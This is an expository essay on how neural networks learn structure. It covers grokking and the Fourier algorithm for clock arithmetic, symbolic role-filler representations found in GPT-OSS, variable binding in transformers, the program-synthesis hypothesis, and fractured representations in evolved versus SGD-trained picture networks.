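Some limits on learning rest on unproved assumptions, and a prominent assumption of this kind was refuted in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, which is fewer than any such bound when n is large enough. Many results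 about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support.

The theorems on parity, universality and convolution do not depend on it. The NP-completeness of training three units also stands, because the new algorithm's running time still grows much faster than any fixed power of n. Abbe and colleagues also cite the limit that no efficient learner can learn every function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. This limit assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but cannot be inverted efficiently. An algorithm that is faster than exponential but still not efficient does not rule them out.

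The difficulty of learning sparse parity with noise is less certain. Gaussian elimination fails if even a few labels are wrong, and researchers believe that every method then needs about as many steps as trying the possible subsets, with an exponent that grows in proportion to k. If so, SGD is close to the best possible learner for this problem. Michael Alekhnovich stated the conjecture in 2003 as a separate assumption, so refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not refute it. But the conjecture is unproven, and the main evidence for it is that nobody has found a faster method, which was also a reason for believing the Exponential Time Hypothesis before it was refuted.

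### Theorems about structure itself

More recent theorems concern the form that a trained network takes. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2025), in *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery*, study data in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input, for example only on x₁ + x₂. They prove that, under certain conditions, training removes nearly all of the first layer's response to the irrelevant directions.

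The irrelevant part of the input acts on the network like random noise added to each unit's bias. At least one fixed shift of the biases gives a loss no higher than the average over this noise, so the noise is never needed. A small penalty on large weights then favours removing it. For example, suppose a network with one input computes relu(wx + b)³ and the correct output is always 1. The best solution is w = 0 and b = 1, which ignores the input. But if the bias is fixed at 0, the network can produce a nonzero output only by using the random input, and only a large penalty pushes w to zero.

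For their theorem, training must stop at a point where the gradient is at most ρ and the loss does not curve downwards appreciably in any direction. Gradient descent with occasional small random nudges reaches such points. If W⊥ is the part of the first layer's weights that responds to irrelevant directions, then

size of W⊥ ≤ ρ / (2λ − √(Kρ))

where λ is the strength of the penalty and K limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. With K = 1, ρ = 0.000001 and λ = 0.001, the bound is 0.001. It applies to smooth networks of any depth and width.

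The theorem of Tsikouras and colleagues assumes normally distributed inputs and establishes only which input directions the network ignores. It does not guarantee correct predictions on new inputs, and a network that ignored its input completely would also satisfy the inequality. In their experiment, 1,000 hidden units aligned with the one relevant direction, but the input had only two dimensions.

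Wang and Wang (2025), in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*, study algebraic rules, mainly group operations such as addition on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They analyse a two-layer network whose hidden units square their input, and show that its loss depends on the weights only through the averages, across all hidden units, of certain products of weights. The loss is zero when some of these averages equal 1 and the others equal 0, so continuous weights can satisfy a set of yes-or-no conditions. They also show how to combine solutions to parts of a task into a solution to the whole.

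Wang and Wang then treat the network as infinitely wide and prove that gradient descent drives each average towards its required value independently of the others. The proof requires starting weights drawn from a bell curve, products of an odd number of weights (at least three), and training dynamics that stay the same when a unit's weights are rotated. Ordinary training does not meet the third condition, although designers can choose an architecture that enforces it. Wang and Wang call their results an idealised foundation. The results give sufficient conditions for gradient descent to find a symbolic solution, but ordinary networks trained on clock arithmetic do not satisfy all of them, so explaining what those networks learn requires looking inside them.

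## Algorithms and symbolic structure found inside trained networks

Anyone who can understand "the dog bit the man" can also understand "the man bit the dog". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity, and in 1988 they used it as an argument against neural networks. If a mind builds its thoughts by putting parts into roles, it can swap the parts, so a mind that can have one of these thoughts can also have the other. If a network's representations have no parts, nothing in its design explains why the two abilities occur together.

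*Systematicity redux*, a later paper, states the challenge as a dilemma. A network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, while one that explains it by implementing a language of symbols is not an alternative to the classical theory. Some neuroscientists reply that human thought is less systematic than proponents of the challenge assume. Researchers can also address the challenge experimentally by training a network with no built-in symbols and then looking for symbols inside it.

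### A clock that nobody programmed

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, where counting past 96 returns to 0. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 follows 4. Trained on half of the table, it got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly all the entries right.

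This is the grokking mentioned earlier, and the length of the delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In a task about combining permutations, a network trained on 25–30% of the table took 40–50% longer to generalise for each further 1% of the data that Power and colleagues removed. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition, the numbers lay around a circle.

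Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained the circle. They trained a transformer with one layer to add on a clock of 113 numbers, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and worked out its procedure from the weights:

1. Turn each input number a into an angle A = 360° × k × a/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and store the angle's cosine and sine.
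2. Combine the two inputs' angles A and B using the school identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. Give each possible answer c, with angle C, the score cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The cosine and sine of C are constants, so the output layer can compute this as a weighted sum.
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

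On an ordinary 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. To add 9 and 5, the procedure places them at 270° and 150°. The cosines are 0 and −0.866, and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities then give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.866, which belong to 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. A further frequency, k = 5, gives the right answer a clearer lead:

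| Distance from the right answer, in hours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score with k = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

With 113 numbers and a single frequency, the right answer would score only 0.0015 more than the best wrong answer. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

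The network has to approximate the multiplications in step 2 because its ReLU units do not multiply. For k = 14, it computes roughly 44.6 cos A cos B − 43.6 sin A sin B, whereas the two coefficients would be equal in the exact identity.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the waves found in its weights by altering the trained network and measuring its loss. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

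| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five frequencies | 5.27 |

Removing the parts of the network that the algorithm doesn't explain improves its performance, while removing the parts that the algorithm needs makes it perform worse than guessing uniformly at random. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the algorithm than a resemblance between its weights and a known formula.

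Once they knew the algorithm, the team could measure its progress during training. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric circuit grew steadily while the error on new pairs stayed high. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. Memorisation and the circuit both fit the training pairs, but the circuit does so with smaller weights. The team's networks never generalised without weight decay or some other penalty. The million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, but it trained on random batches, and they found that this kind of noise also helps networks generalise. Training may therefore favour the algorithm for more than one reason.

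Networks with other designs also learn this kind of solution. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network, also using tests that alter the weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other mathematical groups, such as permutations. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), simple one-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the clock, which would be 56 for 113, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Changing the training settings can also change the mechanism.

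The training data contained only sums and answers, so gradient descent found this procedure without any worked steps. But the procedure has no symbolic structure. After step 2, the network holds only the angle of the total, which is the same for 9 + 5, 5 + 9 and 10 + 4. To address the question Fodor and Pylyshyn raised, researchers need a task in which the network has to remember which item goes where.

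### Words in roles

Neural networks represent a phrase as a vector, a list of numbers. Adding the vectors of its words would lose their order, so "house boat" and "boat house" would have the same vector. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a method that keeps the order, called tensor product representation. It gives one vector to each word, called a filler, and another to each position, called a role.

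Suppose "house" is (1, 2), "boat" is (3, 1), the role "first word" is (1, 0) and the role "second word" is (1, 1). Adding the two word vectors gives (4, 3) in either order. The tensor product instead multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector to produce a grid. "House" as the first word becomes a grid with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and "boat" as the second word becomes one with rows (3, 3) and (1, 1). The sum of the two grids represents the phrase "house boat".

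| Phrase | Top row | Bottom row | Column 1 − column 2 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| house boat | 4, 3 | 3, 1 | (1, 2) = house | (3, 1) = boat |
| boat house | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | (3, 1) = boat | (1, 2) = house |

The two phrases now have different grids, and subtracting one column from the other recovers the first word. Smolensky proposed this as a design for networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, with Smolensky among them, asked whether ordinary networks arrive at it by themselves. They looked for vectors of the form

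representation = W(filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …) + b

where ⊗ is the tensor product, W is a table of weights and b is a constant vector. W can stretch and rotate the grid until a person sees no pattern in the numbers, while a later layer can still separate the words.

Their test, called DISCOVER, starts with a hypothesis about what the fillers and roles are. The researchers then train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to make the formula match the network's own vectors as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and let the rest of the network produce its answer.

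They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. For four kinds of network, a formula whose roles were each letter's position counted from both ends of the list averaged at least 97.3% accuracy on every task. Formulas that recorded which letters were present but not their positions did badly, except on a sorting task, where the original order does not matter. Extra parameters cannot explain the success, because a formula with 729 roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than the position formula, which had 21.

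The main experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's open-weight language model. The tasks were arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three language tasks, such as turning a sentence into the passive. Without any intervention, the model's accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and above 96% on the rest. McCoy and colleagues then replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input, in every layer, with vectors from the formula. The largest average drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic. The best formulas used roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and treated each word's vector as representing that word and everything before it.

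They could also edit the representations. Subtracting "polite" as an adjective of the object and adding it as an adjective of the subject should make the model behave as if it had read a sentence where "polite" describes the subject.

| Edit to the model's representation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number, as from −2 + 3 × −4 to −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
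| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the gardener" in the same way | 89.2% |

The average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. When moving a relative clause required a verb in it to change from plural to singular, the model usually made that change. Edits to a word's identity worked almost as well when the team altered only that word's vector. Edits to a word's role worked much less well that way, so the model seems to spread information about structure across many words.

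The model could still be storing "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items, like separate words in a dictionary. To test this, the team left some pairs of filler and role out of the data used to fit the formula, then used the formula to predict them. If fillers and roles were not combined systematically, the formula could only guess, given three unseen pairs, which of three words went in which of three places, and would be right one time in six. For GPT-OSS, the formula did substantially better than chance on every task except arithmetic.

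### Is it symbolic enough?

McCoy and colleagues note several limits of their method. People have to propose the roles, and a role scheme can fit without being the one the network uses. For example, roles that count from both ends can imitate a network that counts only from the left. Several other proposals for storing symbols in vectors are special cases of the same formula, so the test cannot tell them apart. The method also describes the form of the vectors without explaining how the network computes them.

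McCoy and colleagues also discuss why networks often fail to handle familiar words in new positions. Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for the combinations in its training data. Their own test does not rule this out, because they withheld pairs only from the formula, and the network had been trained on all of them.

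They answer the 1988 dilemma with limitivism, Smolensky's term for the view that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. Their test on complex sentences supports this view. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS's middle layer produces for the sentence's full stop. The decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences exactly from the model's own vectors and 96% from the formula's vectors, although it was trained only on the model's. The formula's vectors appear to be a less noisy version of a pattern in the model's.

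These results refute the claim that a network has constituent structure only if a designer puts it there. They do not fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who demanded a theory on which thought must be systematic, not just one on which it can be. The structure came from the task rather than the design, since the sorting networks had the same architectures as the others but did not need to record input order. Language models may also get their symbolic structure from text written by people with symbolic minds, and McCoy and colleagues point out that these models see orders of magnitude more language than a child does. Children might therefore still need symbols, or a bias towards them, from the start.

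### Learning what a variable refers to

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tracked how a transformer developed one kind of symbolic structure, variable binding, during training. Variable binding means attaching a value to a name so that a procedure can use whatever value the name currently has. For example, a program might contain the lines k = 2, j = k, b = 7 and w = j, and then ask for w. The answer is 2, because w gets its value from j and j gets its value from k, while b is irrelevant. They trained a transformer with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 programs, each with 16 assignments and a question that required following a chain of one to four steps.

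For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the network learned to answer with the number on the first line of the program, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99%, regardless of the chain's length or the answer's position.

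A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer can read and add to. Attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's. To find the mechanism, the researchers ran each program alongside a copy with a different number at the start of the chain. They then replaced individual vectors in the original run with those from the copy and checked whether the answer changed to the new number. In programs that the shortcuts could not solve, the number moved along the chain, one assignment at a time, in layers 6 to 9. It reached the variable in the question by about layer 10, and the last layer passed it to the output. One attention head took part in two different steps of the chain, which suggests that the model reuses an operation rather than having a separate circuit for each step.

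The residual stream also stored variable names and values separately. Wu and colleagues identified 10 components of the vectors that encode the number and 26 that encode the variable's name. Swapping only the number components between programs changed the answer as intended 92% of the time, and swapping only the name components did so 87% of the time. They conclude that the network uses the residual stream as an addressable memory, looking up values by name as an ordinary computer does.

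The network kept some of what it had learned earlier. When the answer was on the first line, the number still went straight to the end of the program in the earliest layers, as it had when the network relied on the shortcut. According to the same measurements, the second-line shortcut faded. The finished system thus combines a general procedure with a special case that a programmer writing it by hand would leave out.

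Two points limit the conclusion. A transformer's attention mechanism already lets one position look up another by its contents, so the architecture helped more with binding than a fully connected network would have. The programs also had at most four steps, which the network handled in successive layers. A chain with many more steps than the network has layers would run into the limit that concerns Chollet, on how many steps a network can perform in a single pass.

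### Deep learning as program synthesis

Findings like these have encouraged a bolder idea, common among researchers at leading AI companies and those who reverse-engineer networks, that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis. On this view, gradient descent finds simple programs that explain the training data, and those programs keep working on new data because they capture how the data arose. A program here means a procedure built from small pieces that each use only a few inputs. Every network trivially runs such a procedure, since it multiplies and adds, so the claim is about the further organisation that training creates.

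The ideal behind the hypothesis is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It includes every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a program 10 bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. It predicts extremely well in theory, but no computer can carry it out. Advocates think that gradient descent gets similar results by building up a program gradually, without listing the alternatives.

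The hypothesis would explain why a network with enough capacity to memorise random labels still generalises when trained on real ones. On this account, the network finds a short program that fits the real data, and it memorises random labels because no such program exists for them. But this requires training to favour simple programs, and the usual loss function does not measure simplicity.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers one possible explanation for this preference. In many networks, some changes to the weights don't affect the output. In the exclusive-or network with a third hidden unit, for example, the weights entering that unit have no effect when the weight leaving it is zero. A solution that leaves more weights free fills more of the space of possible settings.

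Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is u² + v², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a disc of radius 0.01, with an area of about 0.0003. If v has no effect and the loss is only u², they form a strip of width 0.02 and length 2, with an area of 0.04, which is 127 times as large. In general, the size of the region with loss below ε shrinks like ε^λ. The exponent λ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, and a smaller λ means a simpler solution in this sense. The theory shows that averaging over all the weights, as in the coin example earlier, scores a solution by approximately

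n × L + λ × log n

where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss on them and lower scores are better. With 10,000 examples and equally good fits, this favours the strip over the disc by roughly 100 to 1.

Gradient descent, however, follows a single path instead of averaging, and advocates accept that nobody has shown in general that this path favours the same solutions. In the clock network, the known source of the preference is weight decay.

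Gradient descent also fails to find some short programs. Computing the parity of a hidden subset of 30 bits takes one line of code, yet standard training does no better than guessing. Power and colleagues trained a network on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and it only memorised its training examples, even when given 95% of the table. Advocates can reply that gradient descent reaches programs by small improvements, so it finds the ones whose partial versions already help. That would explain the failure on parity, where knowing part of the subset is useless. But it weakens the hypothesis to the claim that deep learning finds programs it can build in useful stages, whereas Solomonoff's ideal favours short programs regardless of how hard they are to find.

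It is also hard to say which program a network contains. When training turned "or" into exclusive-or in the earlier example, the rounded outputs switched at a definite point, but the mechanism has no natural boundary between the two programs. Advocates agree that making the hypothesis precise requires a mathematical definition of programs in a space of continuous weights, and no such definition exists yet.

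### A small and selected sample

Decoded networks are the best evidence for the hypothesis, but researchers did not choose them at random. Nanda and colleagues picked a task with well-understood mathematics and a one-layer network with strong weight decay, and still needed a lot of manual work. McCoy and colleagues had to guess suitable roles in advance, and they used sentences and problems from fixed templates. Even in their small network, Wu and colleagues could not trace the number all the way through some four-step chains, although the network answered almost every question correctly.

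Hand-picked cases, however many, cannot show how much of a large model works this way. Tools that work on large language models usually explain only a small part of what the model does. The rest could be orderly in a way the tools miss, or it could be a collection of shortcuts like the first-line rule.

Failure to find a program in a network is also hard to interpret. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running classic video games, for instance by disabling one transistor at a time. The methods revealed little about how the chip works, even though it was running programs. This shows that a network could contain a program that current tools miss, but it isn't evidence that any particular network does.

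The name of the hypothesis is also disputed. In computer science, "program synthesis" has for about 60 years meant searching a limited space of programs, often with logical solvers, for one that meets a requirement. One specialist in that field objected that the hypothesis seemed to amount only to the claim that programs are elaborate curves, and recommended the term "program induction". The reply was that "synthesis" fits better because gradient descent constructs a solution instead of listing candidates. The specialist answered that listing candidates is a standard method of program synthesis.

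After rereading the argument with "Solomonoff induction" in place of "program synthesis", the specialist found it so reasonable that they wondered who disagreed. But they expected gradient descent to find fairly simple programs, not the simplest ones. They also expected networks, by default, to be about as modular as living things or programs produced by simulated evolution, with clear parts in many places and much strange, fragile coupling between them.

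## Whether networks trained by gradient descent organise what they learn

In the exclusive-or network with a split unit, two copies did the work of one unit, and the duplication could not be detected from the output. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that training towards a fixed goal tends to produce this kind of disorder on a much larger scale. They call it a fractured entangled representation (FER).

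A representation is fractured when a network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, for example if it adds up pencils one way and chickens another. It is entangled when pieces that should be independent interfere, so that changing the hair colour in a generated portrait also changes the plants in the background. The opposite, a unified factored representation (UFR), has one mechanism for each concept and keeps unrelated concepts apart. A preference for short programs would not guarantee a UFR, because the most compact network that draws a skull might have no separate control for its jaw.

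### A network that draws one picture

Kumar and colleagues study compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which Kenneth Stanley, one of the team, introduced in 2007. A CPPN computes the colour of one pixel at a time. Its inputs are the pixel's horizontal position x and vertical position y, both from −1 to 1, its distance from the centre, and a constant, and its outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel draws a picture that is a complete record of its behaviour, whereas a language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to inspect everything it does. Each hidden unit also produces one number per pixel, so its output can be drawn as a picture too, and an observer can see how the image develops from layer to layer.

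The units use a mixture of functions, including sine waves, which repeat, and the Gaussian g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1, which has the same value at x and −x. Suppose a face needs eyes at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. Because g is 0.56 at both places, a single further unit that responds when g is near 0.56 can draw both eyes. Changing that target value to 0.40 moves the eyes outwards together, to about −0.60 and 0.60. Another network could draw almost the same face with a separate unit for each eye, both taking x directly as input. Changing one number in that network moves one eye and leaves the face lopsided.

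### Breeding networks

Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) in 2002. It evolves a network's wiring and weights together, without gradients. NEAT describes a network by a list of genes, some for units and some for connections. A mutation can change a weight, add a connection, or split an existing connection by placing a new unit in the middle of it. The population starts with very small networks, which grow over the generations.

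NEAT can also cross two parents. This is risky when two networks do the same job with their units in a different order. If one parent lists a left-eye unit and then a right-eye unit, and the other lists them in reverse, a careless mixture could have two left-eye units. NEAT therefore gives each gene an innovation number when it first appears, and descendants keep that number. When NEAT crosses a parent that has genes 1, 2, 3 and 5 with one that has genes 1, 2 and 4, it matches genes 1 and 2 and treats the others as additions. The original algorithm also used speciation, which groups similar networks to keep the population diverse.

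Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, let people breed CPPNs with a version of NEAT. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced 15 mutated offspring. Users could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. The site left out speciation because users with different tastes already kept the pictures varied. It set no target. Most CPPNs draw shapeless blobs, but users found thousands of recognisable pictures, often by accident. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one lineage from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car.

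### One skull, two networks

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network that generates a Picbreeder skull as an ordinary layered network that does exactly the same computation. Wherever an evolved connection skipped a layer, they added units that pass the value along unchanged. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. They call the method SGD, although every step used all 65,536 pixels. The second network's skull looks identical to the original.

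The hidden units of the two networks produce very different pictures. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different units draw the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole evolved network contains only 24 distinct pictures. In the trained copy, the two sides of the skull differ in all 12 hidden layers and match only at the output.

The team varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture to see what each weight does. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, and the picture still looks like a skull. In the trained copy, varying single weights distorts the face and breaks its symmetry. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem around the top of the fruit.

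A network can also store orderly information in combinations of units, in which case the individual units would look disordered. Kumar and colleagues tried to rule this out by plotting the combinations that vary most across the picture, but these looked only slightly tidier than the individual units. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, and again the evolved skull changed sensibly while the copy did not. Networks built only from ReLU units were disordered too.

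The evidence consists of three pictures that the team judged by eye. They published every weight sweep but displayed only a selection. The choice of targets also favours evolution, since each came from a tidy network, and users may have kept breeding the pictures that mutated in interesting ways. However, the targets' origin guarantees that a tidy setting of the copy's weights existed, and gradient descent did not find it. The loss did not reward finding it, and the copy saw every pixel during training, so there were no new cases to which it could have applied a general rule for symmetry.

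Kumar and colleagues restrict their claim that SGD produces FER to "conventional SGD", meaning SGD on a fixed architecture with a single target. They expect evolutionary methods that optimise toward a fixed target to produce FER as well. Their comparison changes the optimiser, the origin of the architecture, the objective and the role of people together, so it cannot show which of these matters. Later experiments vary some of them separately.

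### Keeping the wiring

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested the architecture by keeping the wiring of an evolved network and retraining its weights. In the layered version, they preserved the zero weights and the weights of 1 that only pass a value along, gave the others new random values, and trained with Adam. With suitable settings, the hidden pictures tended markedly towards symmetry, but training never recovered the evolved solution. Kumar and colleagues tried three times to train the original evolved wiring, before they rewrote it in layers, and each attempt got stuck without reproducing the skull. The right wiring therefore makes tidy solutions more likely but can also make training harder.

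Do and colleagues also looked for good wiring without copying it from evolution. Their method, similarity-based pruning, trains a fully connected network and then repeats three steps:

1. Compare the pictures of all the units in a layer, and pair each unit with the one it most resembles.
2. If the resemblance exceeds a threshold, delete one of the two at random.
3. Continue training the remaining weights.

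On the skull, the method cut 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining hidden pictures were clearly more symmetric. It removes more than duplicates, because the similarity threshold is one divided by the number of active units in the layer. In a layer of 20 active units, a similarity of 0.05 is enough, on a scale where 0 means unrelated patterns and 1 means the same pattern.

To score a network, the team add 0.5 to one nonzero weight at a time, redraw the picture, and ask a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, whether it still shows the same object. The score is the share of weights for which the answer is yes. They compare their method with three standard methods that remove weights or units that seem unimportant.

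| Method | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery Ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanda | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM-Pruner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity-based, trained with Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based, trained with Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity-based, trained with a more exact Muon | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The methods left the same number of weights, so which connections survive matters more than how many. Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each update so that units do not all move in similar directions, reached a lower training error than Adam and produced tidier networks. But even the best pruned networks score far below the benchmark's top scores of 0.63, 0.86 and 0.57, which appear to belong to the evolved originals.

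The score is hard to interpret. Do and colleagues ask the judge whether the altered picture shows "a meaningful semantic change", such as a missing part. A weight that opens the jaw would cause such a change and still pass a test of whether the skull is a skull, whereas a weight with no effect would only pass the test. The team acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and rely on its agreement with their own visual comparisons, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

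Depth was surprisingly important. The skull network became organised with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13, and the best depth was different for other pictures. The team can estimate the best depth from how well a picture compresses as a PNG file, but only to within about six layers, so they still have to search for it.

Their explanation is that tidy solutions are rare in large networks. For a picture made of P parts, drawn by a network with L layers of W units, they estimate that the tidy share of all low-error weight settings is at most

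W! / ((W − P)! × W^(PL))

This share shrinks quickly as the network gets wider or deeper. They also claim that it approaches 1 at the ideal size, leaving training no other kind of solution to reach, but their own figures contradict this. For three parts, the ideal size is six units and two layers, and the formula gives 120/46,656, or 0.0026. The looser version in their theorem gives 0.56. Both are upper limits, so neither could show that the share is close to 1. A small simulation does support the general trend. Networks that learned to combine three striped patterns were most often organised at the predicted width of six, and less often when they were wider.

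### Changing the objective

The skull's ancestors became symmetric between iterations 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull, and a face with eyes and a mouth also appeared before the skull did. Later mutations built on both. Gradient descent trained a network directly on the skull, and the two sides improved separately. Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have a similar problem, since they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time and may develop makeshift arithmetic just for calculus.

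An older experiment also suggests that the objective matters more than the optimiser. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had many more units and connections than the ones that first produced the pictures. Size is only an indirect sign of disorder, but the result is hard to attribute to gradients because NEAT doesn't use them.

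Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent and the fixed target but added a second goal. Two of them, Stanley and Joel Lehman, also worked on the skull study. Their method trains a helper network, called a unified factored organizer (UFO), alongside the main one. The UFO is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. In one version, its input is a hidden unit's entire picture, and it has to rebuild all 65,536 values from two numbers and a label giving the unit's layer and function. It can do this well only if the pictures belong to a small family of regular patterns. The main network then minimises

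task error + λ × rebuilding error

where λ sets the strength of the second goal. It starts at zero so that the main network can begin learning the task.

Before compression, the method rescales every unit's picture to the same average and spread, so the main network cannot reduce the penalty by making its units fainter. The UFO learns only from the values it already rebuilds best, a quarter of them in the butterfly experiment, because otherwise it would adapt to the irregular patterns instead of making the main network change them. Another version compresses the activity of a whole layer for one input at a time, which scales better to large sets of inputs.

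Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had more symmetric pictures in their hidden units than ordinary ones, but they drew the insect's small body slightly less accurately. The results also varied with the random starting weights. The version that compresses each unit's picture produced many near-duplicates, which makes the network regular but not unified, because it still does the same job in many places.

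The team then used the method on the grokking task described earlier, division modulo 97. They counted the steps until a small transformer got 99% of unseen problems right. The table gives the median of eight runs, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| What the UFO compresses | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 (8) | 1,255,000 (8) |
| Each attention weight, across problems | 8,000 (8) | 11,000 (6) |
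| A layer's attention weights, for one problem | 13,000 (8) | 16,000 (8) |
| Each hidden unit, across problems | 48,000 (7) | No median (1) |
| A layer's hidden units, for one problem | 31,000 (8) | 66,000 (8) |

The best version was 12 times as fast as weight decay alone, and 114 times as fast as training with neither. The larger figure is partly due to a very slow baseline, which weight decay alone speeds up by a factor of 13. The counts also exclude the computation used to train the UFO.

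These results show that gradient descent can find more regular solutions if the loss rewards them, and that the reward can speed up learning, but not that the tidiness in the butterfly pictures causes the speed-up. The largest gains came from compressing attention weights, which the butterfly networks do not have. In one version, a UFO with fixed random weights also made the transformer learn three times as fast, so some of the benefit may come simply from limiting how many ways the transformer's activity can vary.

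### Replacing the people

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI agents in place of its users. The agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no target. They chose pictures to breed, published the results and rated one another's work. Each experiment had 2,000 sessions, and the team repeated it six times.

The agents drew recognisable objects nearly as well as people had, but they kept returning to the same parents and published dozens of near-copies. On a measure of how varied the subjects were, the human archive scored 0.730, the agents' archive 0.696, and random choices 0.692. Giving the agents 1,000 different personalities raised their score to 0.734, but 10–20% of the images in those archives were noisy patterns with no clear subject.

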